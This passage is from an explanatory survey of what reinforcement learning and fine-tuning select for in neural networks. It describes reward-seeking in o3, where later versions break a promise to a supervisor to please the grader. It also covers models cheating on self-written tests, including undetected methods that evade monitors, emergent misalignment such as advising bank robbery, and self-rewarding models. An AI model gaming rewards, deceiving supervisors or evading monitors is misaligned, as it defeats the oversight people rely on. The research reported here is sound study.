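The correspondence leaves out crossover, large mutations, and populations whose members exchange information or displace one another. Large mutations can make changes that small steps can't, such as flipping all four bits of a trap at once. The correspondence therefore doesn't extend most findings about genetic algorithms to gradient descent.

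Random mutation is also inefficient in large networks. In the 7,489-parameter case, the random movement per step is, in theory, about 150 times as large as the average downhill movement. Evolution strategies reduce this noise by trying many random changes and combining them according to their scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch this way requires large populations of random changes.

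Noise can also favor solutions that small changes don't break. If Whitelam and colleagues' search runs long enough with a finite β, the probability that it is at a given parameter setting is proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the loss there. Suppose two valleys have the same lowest loss, and the loss in each grows with the square of the distance from the bottom, but 100 times as fast in one as in the other. The search spends ten times as long in the wider valley if there is one parameter, and ten billion times as long if there are ten parameters that all differ in this way. It can therefore favor a wide valley even if that valley's lowest loss is slightly higher, much as a schema can spread because copying seldom damages it. These figures assume unlimited time and equal noise on every parameter. The noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples and differs between parameters,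 so it may favor wide valleys less strongly or in a different way.

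## Models and measurements of what reinforcement learning selects

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning shares two properties with genetic algorithms. It gives a single reward for a whole sequence, so useless actions can share the credit for a success, and the model's current behavior affects the data it learns from next.

### How a useless choice earns credit

Suppose a coding model makes four attempts to fix a bug and only the first succeeds. In that attempt alone, the model ran the program's tests, which revealed the mistake, and named a variable "result", which made no difference. Each choice has its own parameter, and the model had been making each one 25% of the time.

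| Attempt | Ran the tests | Used the name | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −0.25 |

The last column is the attempt's advantage, which takes the place of the raw reward in each update. The slope of the log-probability is 0.75 if the model made the choice and −0.25 if it didn't. Averaged over the four attempts, the update for running the tests is:

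(0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)) / 4 = 0.1875

The variable name followed the same pattern, so its update is also 0.1875. With a learning rate of 1, both probabilities rise from 25% to about 28.7%.

Such coincidences are common. An irrelevant choice the model makes 25% of the time has a 10.5% chance of appearing in the successful attempt and in none of the others. If an answer contains 200 such independent choices, about 21 of them will get as much credit as running the tests did.

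In other groups the name will turn up mostly in failures and become less likely, so its expected update is zero. Larger groups come closer to that expectation. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the updates compare as follows:

| Attempts in the group | Update for running the tests | Typical size of the update for the name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.1875 | 0.023 |
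| 1,024 | 0.1875 | 0.006 |

But an expected update of zero doesn't pull the name's probability back to 25% after a lucky start. With groups of four, the model takes about 40 updates to run the tests 95% of the time. By then, the name's probability is typically between 18% and 34%. With groups of 64, the range is about 23% to 27%. After that, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the advantages are close to zero and the probability stays roughly where it has drifted.

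This is hitchhiking, but with weaker linkage than in the Royal Road experiments. A string's descendants inherit its useless 0s along with its useful 1s, whereas the model makes both choices anew in each attempt. The linkage is stronger if the model tends to make the two choices together. Suppose it uses the name in 40% of attempts where it runs the tests and in 20% of the others, which is still 25% overall. If training teaches it to run the tests every time without changing these two rates, it will use the name in 40% of all attempts. This increase doesn't depend on sampling luck, so larger groups wouldn't prevent it.

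Finer credit assignment might separate a useful step from irrelevant choices made elsewhere in the same response. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) lists methods that add process rewards, which score intermediate steps instead of only the outcome, and methods that calculate finer advantages. A score for the testing step could separate it from a name the model chose in another step, but not from an irrelevant choice within the testing step.

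### The model produces its own data

Training can reinforce only what the model samples, so it seldom reinforces rare actions. An action with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues that exploration determines which behaviors and motivations the reward evaluates. Millidge's argument about supervised learning doesn't apply to reinforcement learning because the model's exploration influences its training data.

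As training makes successful actions more common, it can remove alternatives. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes earlier studies in which reinforcement learning raised Pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, but lowered Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts does. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 20% and its Pass@16 is 97%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to 0.5% on the second, the average Pass@1 rises to 45% and the average Pass@16 falls to 54%.

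The Royal Road populations lost useful blocks in a similar way, when the descendants of one string displaced the rest. The attempts a language model is likely to make are comparable to such a population, although the model has no rival networks.

### Price's equation for neural networks

The update of 0.1875 in the bug-fixing example is the covariance between the choice and the reward across the four attempts, 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25. This covariance is the selection term of Price's equation before division by the mean fitness. A useless choice and a useless bit therefore spread for the same mathematical reason, which is that each is associated with success in the sample.

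A real network's behaviors share parameters, which calls for a more general equation. Let x be any measurable trait of the network, such as how often it uses a certain name, and let U be the expected reward. If training takes very small steps up the exact slope of U, then:

rate of change of x = ∇x · ∇U

Here ∇x is the list of the trait's slopes with respect to every parameter, and ∇U is the same list for the reward. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is positive if the parameter changes that raise the reward also tend to raise the trait, so it plays the role of the covariance in Price's equation. There is no transmission term, because training changes the network directly instead of producing offspring that may differ from their parents.

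If running the tests and using the name depend on separate parameters, no parameter has a nonzero slope in both lists, so the product is zero. If one shared parameter controls both and each has a probability of 25%, the product is 0.1875 × 0.1875, or about 0.035, and using the name becomes more common along with running the tests. Shared parameters can therefore link two behaviors even if the model never shows both in the same attempt.

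The equation also shows that a rare behavior spreads slowly at first, even when it is rewarded. If a behavior with probability p earns a reward of 1 and its absence earns 0, both slopes are p(1 − p) and the rate of change is [p(1 − p)]². This rate is 0.0625 when p is 50% and about 0.0001 when p is 1%, so the behavior initially spreads more than 600 times as fast from 50% as from 1%.

Like Price's original equation, this one is an identity and can't predict a training run by itself. A prediction also requires knowing the slopes, which change as the network learns. Toy models avoid this problem by assuming a simple relationship between parameters and behavior.

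### Starting conditions in a toy model

The research group Geodesic modeled a policy that chooses among three actions, with one softmax parameter for each. The expected update for an action is its probability multiplied by its advantage, so a common action gets a larger update than a rare one that is equally good.

Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 20% and 10%, while a third earns 0 and has the remaining 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.7. Multiplying this by their probabilities gives updates of 0.14 and 0.07, so the first action becomes more than twice as likely as the second. With very small steps, the first has a probability of about 92.5% and the second about 6.5% when the model's success rate reaches 99%.

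A genetic algorithm with fitness-proportionate selection would keep the ratio at two to one in expectation, because equally fit candidates get the same number of copies each. This form of policy-gradient training instead amplifies an early lead. Geodesic proves that the ratio always grows under these conditions, and notes that the exact behavior depends on the softmax parameters.

When the two good actions start out equally common, chance decides which one becomes more common. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with small groups and a high learning rate ended with widely different mixtures of the two actions, while runs with larger groups and a lower learning rate ended with more similar ones. The simulations used nearly the same method as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way to train language models by comparing each attempt with others on the same prompt.

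Training can even favor a lower-reward action for a while if that action starts out more common. In another version, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a cheat that always succeeds earns 1. If the model starts out working honestly 10% of the time, cheating 1% and failing 89%, honest work gets an update almost eight times as large as cheating does. Once the model has stopped failing and works honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than average and cheating earns well above it, so further training gradually replaces honest work with cheating.

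Geodesic also applied the model to motives. If two patterns of thought lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start tends to take over. Runs that end with different motives can look identical throughout training and differ only in situations training never covered. These are deductions from a simple model, and Geodesic says they don't prove language models will behave this way.

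### When would reward-seeking spread?

Much of this work concerns reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the scoring process will reward and acts accordingly. A model can also earn high rewards without doing so, by learning what works on each kind of task.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model of the competition between these two approaches. Each attempt either involves reward-seeking or relies on a local skill, which helps in only one training environment. If p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, then:

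average reward = p × (success rate with reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (success rate with local skill)

Suppose reward-seeking succeeds 80% of the time but appears in only 1% of attempts, and local skill succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose also that each of these quantities is set by a logistic parameter, and that all the parameters have the same learning rate. In a single environment, the first update to local skill is about 27 times as large as the update to reward-seeking's share of attempts, because nearly every attempt gives the model practice at the local skill. By the time local skill also succeeds 80% of the time, reward-seeking has lost its advantage, and its share is still below 1.1%.

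If the same amount of training is divided among 100 environments, each local skill gets a hundredth as much practice, but training in every environment strengthens reward-seeking if it transfers perfectly. Reward-seeking then rises from 1% to 50% of attempts, while each local skill improves only from 20% to about 25%.

*Physics of RL* predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against number of environments, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is nearly a straight line. The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers between environments better than local skill does. The paper's model also treats the two as separate, although an AI system that can identify what the grader rewards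 may still need local skill to produce it.

Other motivations may transfer as well as reward-seeking does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor equally. It calls the emergence of any of them far from certain, partly because some training techniques can make well-intentioned motivations earn almost as much reward.

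Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure and compare these pressures instead of relying on qualitative arguments. The team verified the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

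The Price-type equation gives a simple reason why more varied training might favor reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* predicts. When training covers many environments, ∇U is an average over all of them, so a strategy that helps in every environment gets contributions from more terms than a strategy that helps in only one.

### Goals that persist through training

Small agents allow controlled tests of how early learning affects later learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had a color and a shape, such as a red cross. In training, an agent could identify its goal by either feature, and the reward was the same whichever one it used.

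Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second, with three million steps on each. Brown and Young put every agent into mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between objects in training. A single score for each object predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

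Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, since learning another feature adds little when one already leads the agent to its goal. Reversing the order of the two goals in training could change the final preferences significantly.

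They could predict many of these preferences by simulating policy-gradient training on a few variables, each representing how much an agent valued one feature. Their success is evidence that simple equations can describe what reinforcement learning selects, at least in mazes. We can't conclude from it whether such equations would also work for language models, which have far more possible goals and features.

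### Drift in a model's reasoning

During reinforcement learning, some language models start to use strange or seemingly meaningless wording in the reasoning they write before they answer. This may be an unintended case of hitchhiking. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this wording in training with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is correct.

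Koller proved that this kind of training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, places no limit on how far the wording can drift, and that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. In the experiments, the wording drifted on new reasoning tasks, where the original model couldn't produce the required behavior.

If the reward depends only on the answer, strange wording in a successful attempt gets credit just as the variable name did. But some of that wording might help the model reason, in which case training would favor it for its own effect and it wouldn't be a hitchhiker. To find out, researchers would have to replace the strange wording with ordinary wording and check whether the model still succeeds.

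### Measuring reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

The most detailed measurements of reward-seeking come from OpenAI's o3 model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested intermediate versions from a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever both lead to the same action. Højmark and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to give two copies of the same version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They measured the version's reward-seeking by how much the two copies' behavior differed in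 the direction of the grader's supposed preference. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test.

In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
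|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its original level, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. This effect should be similar in both copies, so it should mostly cancel out in the comparison.

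Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding evaluations with mostly neutral preferences, such as whether the grader or the users liked double quotes. On average, later versions sided with the grader more often, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described conflicting preferences of two other authorities, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. Later versions could also have sided with the grader more often because they had become better at absorbing facts from documents, but that should have affected every pair of authorities.

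The experiment gives good evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. Because the experiment followed only one run, it doesn't show which part of training was responsible or whether more variety would have strengthened the effect. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

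A reward-seeking model does what the reward encourages, so it isn't gradient hacking, but its reward-seeking may still be hard to train away. If developers penalize a bad action, the model can learn that the grader scores that action low and otherwise continue to seek reward. As long as it predicts the grader correctly, training creates no pressure to weaken the strategy behind its predictions.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a later course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It did not find the increase in reward-seeking seen in o3. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that such training generally produces reward-seekers.

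### A model that chose its own reward

In these measurements, the reward came from outside the model, but *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model supplied it. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the experimenters asked it for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number to train it. They rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to give higher ratings.

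All 60 runs started from the same model and lasted 600 steps. Each used the same 2,400 prompts once, in the same order, with 16 answers per prompt. In half the runs, a follow-up question told the model it could use the reward to shape itself, while in the other half the follow-up question only asked it to grade its answer.

The trained models' outputs nevertheless differed widely. Some contained claims of human-like feelings, others expressed love for the universe or loyalty to a political party, and some contained strings of hyphenated words. The original model's outputs always identified it as Qwen, made by Alibaba. The trained versions' outputs gave identities ranging from Llama-3, a different language model, to "the Guardian Angel of China".

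Within each half of the experiment, the runs differed mainly in their random sampling, so the results fit Geodesic's account, in which small early differences grow. But the judge also changed during training. An update that made one kind of answer more common could also change how the model rated that answer, and the experiment didn't include a fixed judge for comparison, so it can't show how much this contributed. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. Many trained models also answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are poor evidence about what they had learned.

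In one outcome, the model's answers included claims that they were well structured and deserved full marks. Such claims can raise an answer's rating, and training then makes similar answers more common. This is training manipulation in the broad sense, because the model's output influences the evaluation that determines its next update. It resembles the Eurisko rule that recorded itself as the discoverer of other rules, and neither case requires a plan.

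Similar problems can arise when models supply their own training signal. Li (2026) warns in *Co-RL* that self-generated feedback can reinforce a model's biases, make its answers more alike and eventually cause training to collapse. Li instead trains several models that share no parameters and rewards each one according to its peers' outputs, which is closer to a population in which candidates help evaluate one another. This method reduces the models' shared errors, and the trained models scored 3.0% to 8.6% higher on average across seven text benchmarks.

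A model that writes its own training questions can also corrupt its training data. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that invalid questions became more common with each round of such training. Keeping only the questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the share of invalid ones. Ofria's test for faster-copying programs failed similarly because it let through the programs that hid their speed. The remedy in *Questioning the Questions* includes training the model to reject invalid questions and using a fixed copy of the original model to check whether new questions are really different.

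### Behavior that researchers trained in on purpose

None of the experimenters in these studies set out to make o3 follow its grader or to give Qwen a new identity. Experiments that deliberately create a behavior instead test what a model can do once it has it.

Højmark and colleagues checked their measurements on one such model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward. Giving the models opposite beliefs about what the grader preferred shifted the original's behavior toward that preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. The larger shift suggests that the method detects reward-seeking where there is good reason to expect it, and that training a model in one kind of cheating can make it more responsive to graders in general.

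Models that researchers deliberately trained to limit their exploration have also resisted later reinforcement learning.

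## Fine-tuning experiments in which unrelated traits travel together

Under gradient descent, a useless or harmful behavior can spread if it depends on parameters that training is changing for another reason, even though a useless parameter can't hitchhike. Since 2025, researchers have found several cases in which fine-tuning a model on one thing changed something apparently unrelated.

### Learning to read digits from noise

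In subliminal learning, a student model learning to imitate some of a teacher model's outputs also picks up a trait that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its simplest version. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, plus a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labeled digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same earlier layers.

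The student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did. It trains only on images of random noise, learning to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs. Afterward it classifies real digits much better than chance, although it never trained on any.

A model with two shared parameters, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Let the useful output be w₁ + w₂ and the extra output w₁ − ½w₂, with both parameters starting at zero. Training the teacher until its useful output reaches 1 moves both parameters to 0.5, which also moves the extra output to 0.25. Gradient descent then trains two students to produce an extra output of 0.25:

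| | w₁ | w₂ | Extra output | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Student with the same formula for the extra output | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Student whose extra output is w₁ − 2w₂ | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The first student gains a tenth of the teacher's skill, even though w₂ moves the wrong way. The second student gets slightly worse, because the same number means something different in its network. A second extra output that mixed w₁ and w₂ differently would let the first student recover both parameters and the whole skill. Li, Ying and colleagues likewise found that the number of extra outputs limits how much a student can learn.

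Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for a single small step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters since the shared start, and let J be the table of slopes of the imitated outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is:

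Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the inputs, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, never away from it. If the teacher took one small step that lowered its own loss, the student's step would, to a first approximation, also lower that loss or leave it unchanged. However, *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step. As training moves the models away from their starting point, the slopes change and the guarantee no longer holds.

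*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the digit experiment through full training runs, with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of steps, the update that improved the match with the teacher also pointed in a direction that lowers the digit classification loss. The update was nearly at right angles to the direction that lowers this loss fastest, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small bias accumulated over training.

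When Kitkana and Arora removed just the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the student gained the skill through the overlap between the two updates. The overlap is the product ∇x · ∇U from the Price-type equation, with digit performance as the trait and the match with the teacher as the score.

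### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in language models. They gave a teacher model a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the animal prompt, on the remaining answers. The student often named the same animal when asked for its favorite.

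Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Its rank sets how many independent directions that addition can use. For a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf varied as follows:

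| LoRA rank | Answers that mentioned a wolf |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are Qwen", differed between fine-tuning and testing. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on LoRA settings and context. That conclusion may not extend beyond the open models they tested, because Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public. The digit network also shows that shared parameters can carry a skill without LoRA.

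In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. The teacher's prompt about cats, for example, acts much like such a vector. It slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student that imitates those numbers learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher generated its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer.

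The optimizer also mattered. With plain gradient descent, the student didn't learn the vector, because a few parameters with very large slopes dominated the updates. Adam rescales each parameter's slope, which allowed the student to learn from the small but consistent signal.

This account helps explain why teacher and student need the same starting model. A direction that means "cat" in one model affects numbers differently in another. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vector helped it predict numbers from a teacher of the same kind, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network and notes that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys the signal.

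Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed the animal a model named as its favorite without using a teacher. They took lists of uniformly random numbers, calculated how training on each number would affect the model's answer, and left selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. These preliminary results suggest that the link between numbers and animals lies in a particular model's parameters.

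The preference for cats resembles a hitchhiker because it spreads along with something the training score rewards. But a hitchhiking 0 doesn't contribute to the success of the 1s beside it, whereas the steering vector that produces the preference also improves the student's predictions of the numbers. Biologists make a similar distinction between linked genes, which are inherited together but can be separated by crossover, and a pleiotropic gene, which has several effects that crossover can't separate.

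Neural networks fall somewhere between the two. Many parameter changes can fit the same data, and some of them don't carry the trait. The fully fine-tuned language models ended up with changes of this kind, and so did the digit students after Kitkana and Arora altered the students' updates.

More complex traits can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found transfer of new skills, a behavior that appears only after a trigger, and a tendency to cheat in a game. The transfer from teacher to student was always partial, and its extent depended on the training setup. A skill tested on a different base model didn't transfer. Some skills also held up better on unfamiliar inputs than a steering vector trained for the same task, so Blank and colleagues' explanation probably doesn't cover every case.

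### From insecure code to broader misbehavior

Jan Betley and colleagues found another unexpected link in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

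In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject alone doesn't cause the effect.

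Several versions of OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned after Wang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a complete example answer, so the broader behavior can't have come from hidden details in someone else's text. Wang and colleagues suggested that training had strengthened a representation the model already had.

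In another control, Betley and colleagues had the user ask for the insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment, which seemed to show that the implied intention mattered more than the code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) weakened this result in *Conditional misalignment*, where they found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers when a test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

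The same dependence on context appeared when the training data mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. One version of the test used standard questions, and the other added a prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the code examples.

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python prompt, 20% insecure code | Python prompt, 90% insecure code |
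|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In a simpler example, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The harmless recipes had confined the link between poisonous recipes and other harmful behavior to contexts that resembled the harmful examples, but had not removed it.

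### Why does the misbehavior spread?

One explanation is that the harmful behaviors share internal features. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into millions of simpler features, to find those that became more active after fine-tuning. One was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

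Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. A model might therefore represent several kinds of harm together because they occurred together in its original training data.

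In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil persona. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the examples produced more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Each figure comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, which somewhat exaggerates the effect, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

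The format of the examples also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average without changing the underlying content. No single internal direction explained every case. The directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar in one model, but the direction for insecure code was almost at right angles to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

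The evidence on features is stronger about causes, because changing a feature changed the model's behavior, but the evidence on distance better explains why misalignment is so uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers afterward. The two explanations are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens features that some prompts use and others don't. The results are evidence against a single evil direction that every dataset strengthens.

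In emergent misalignment, unlike in hitchhiking, the additional harmful answers never appear in the scored examples. A genetic algorithm copies and scores the string that contains the hitchhiker. But the fine-tuning loss doesn't measure what the model says about bank robbery, so it doesn't directly penalize a change in those answers.

There is also no sign that the misaligned behavior actively resists removal. Wang and colleagues removed it, as measured by their tests, by training on about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues could still elicit it with code-related prompts after training on 10,000 such examples, but active resistance isn't needed to explain this. Ordinary conversations contain few code-related cues, so training on them puts little pressure on behavior that depends on those cues.

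### Confining a behavior to removable parameters

If two behaviors appear together because they share parameters, developers might prevent this by controlling which parameters are updated for each one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduces a method of this kind, also called gradient routing, to localize a network's abilities in regions that developers choose in advance.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. Its version, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to a trained model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. Both adapters are active while the model attempts a task. A monitor then looks for cheating:

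| Monitor's result | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating detected | Normal | Normal |
| Cheating detected | None | Doubled |

Developers delete the forget adapter after training. To make sure the model still works without it, they run some of the training with only the retain adapter active, usually on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat. Adam's rescaling would cancel much of the difference between the normal, missing and doubled updates, so GRAFT calculates the scale from what the slopes would have been without routing.

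The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target value, and it earned the reward if its solution passed a test that the model also supplied. It could cheat by supplying a test that always passed, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first method.

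When the researchers penalized detected cheating, the model stopped using tests that always passed but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Ofria's filter against faster-copying programs failed in the same way. GRAFT doesn't reward a model for avoiding detection, because the monitor never changes the reward. With both adapters active, the model supplied trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Without routing, deleting the same adapter left a cheating rate of about 22%.

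This success may have depended on the order in which the model learned to cheat. Once it regularly used the detected method, the other methods offered little extra reward, so training did little to reinforce them. But order can't explain every result. In some smaller experiments, the model kept using undetected methods throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them. The adapter may have learned something common to both kinds of cheating, though the researchers consider their evidence for this weak. GRAFT fails when what the adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind.

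GRAFT can also remove useful skills. An attempt with no detected cheating updates both adapters, so part of an honest skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. This is closer to ordinary linkage than the earlier examples, because separate behaviors are removed together only because they are in the same adapter. Training can also fail when the model cheats in every attempt, which leaves no honest solutions to reinforce. Training the retain adapter on its own helps with this. Without that step, performance fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments.

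GRAFT's designers choose the parameters in advance, and the monitor determines which attempts should update them, whereas the genetic algorithm methods that learn linkage discover which parts belong together. In this respect GRAFT is more like cooperative coevolution, which keeps a separate population for each part of a string. GRAFT's separation is less complete, because both adapters learn from the same reward whenever the monitor detects nothing. The routing rule sends the updates from cheating to the forget adapter, which does nothing itself to attract them.

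The reinforcement learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and simple monitors with deliberately chosen blind spots. The researchers also selected tasks where penalties were known to fail. In a supervised test with a 32-billion-parameter model, based on a single training run, GRAFT produced no cheating on 99 tasks even when a prompt encouraged it, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30%. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

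*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied routing during a model's original training to put dangerous knowledge into modules that developers can switch off. Anthropic, which had researchers on the project, says it hasn't tested the method at the scale of its leading models. It also says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.
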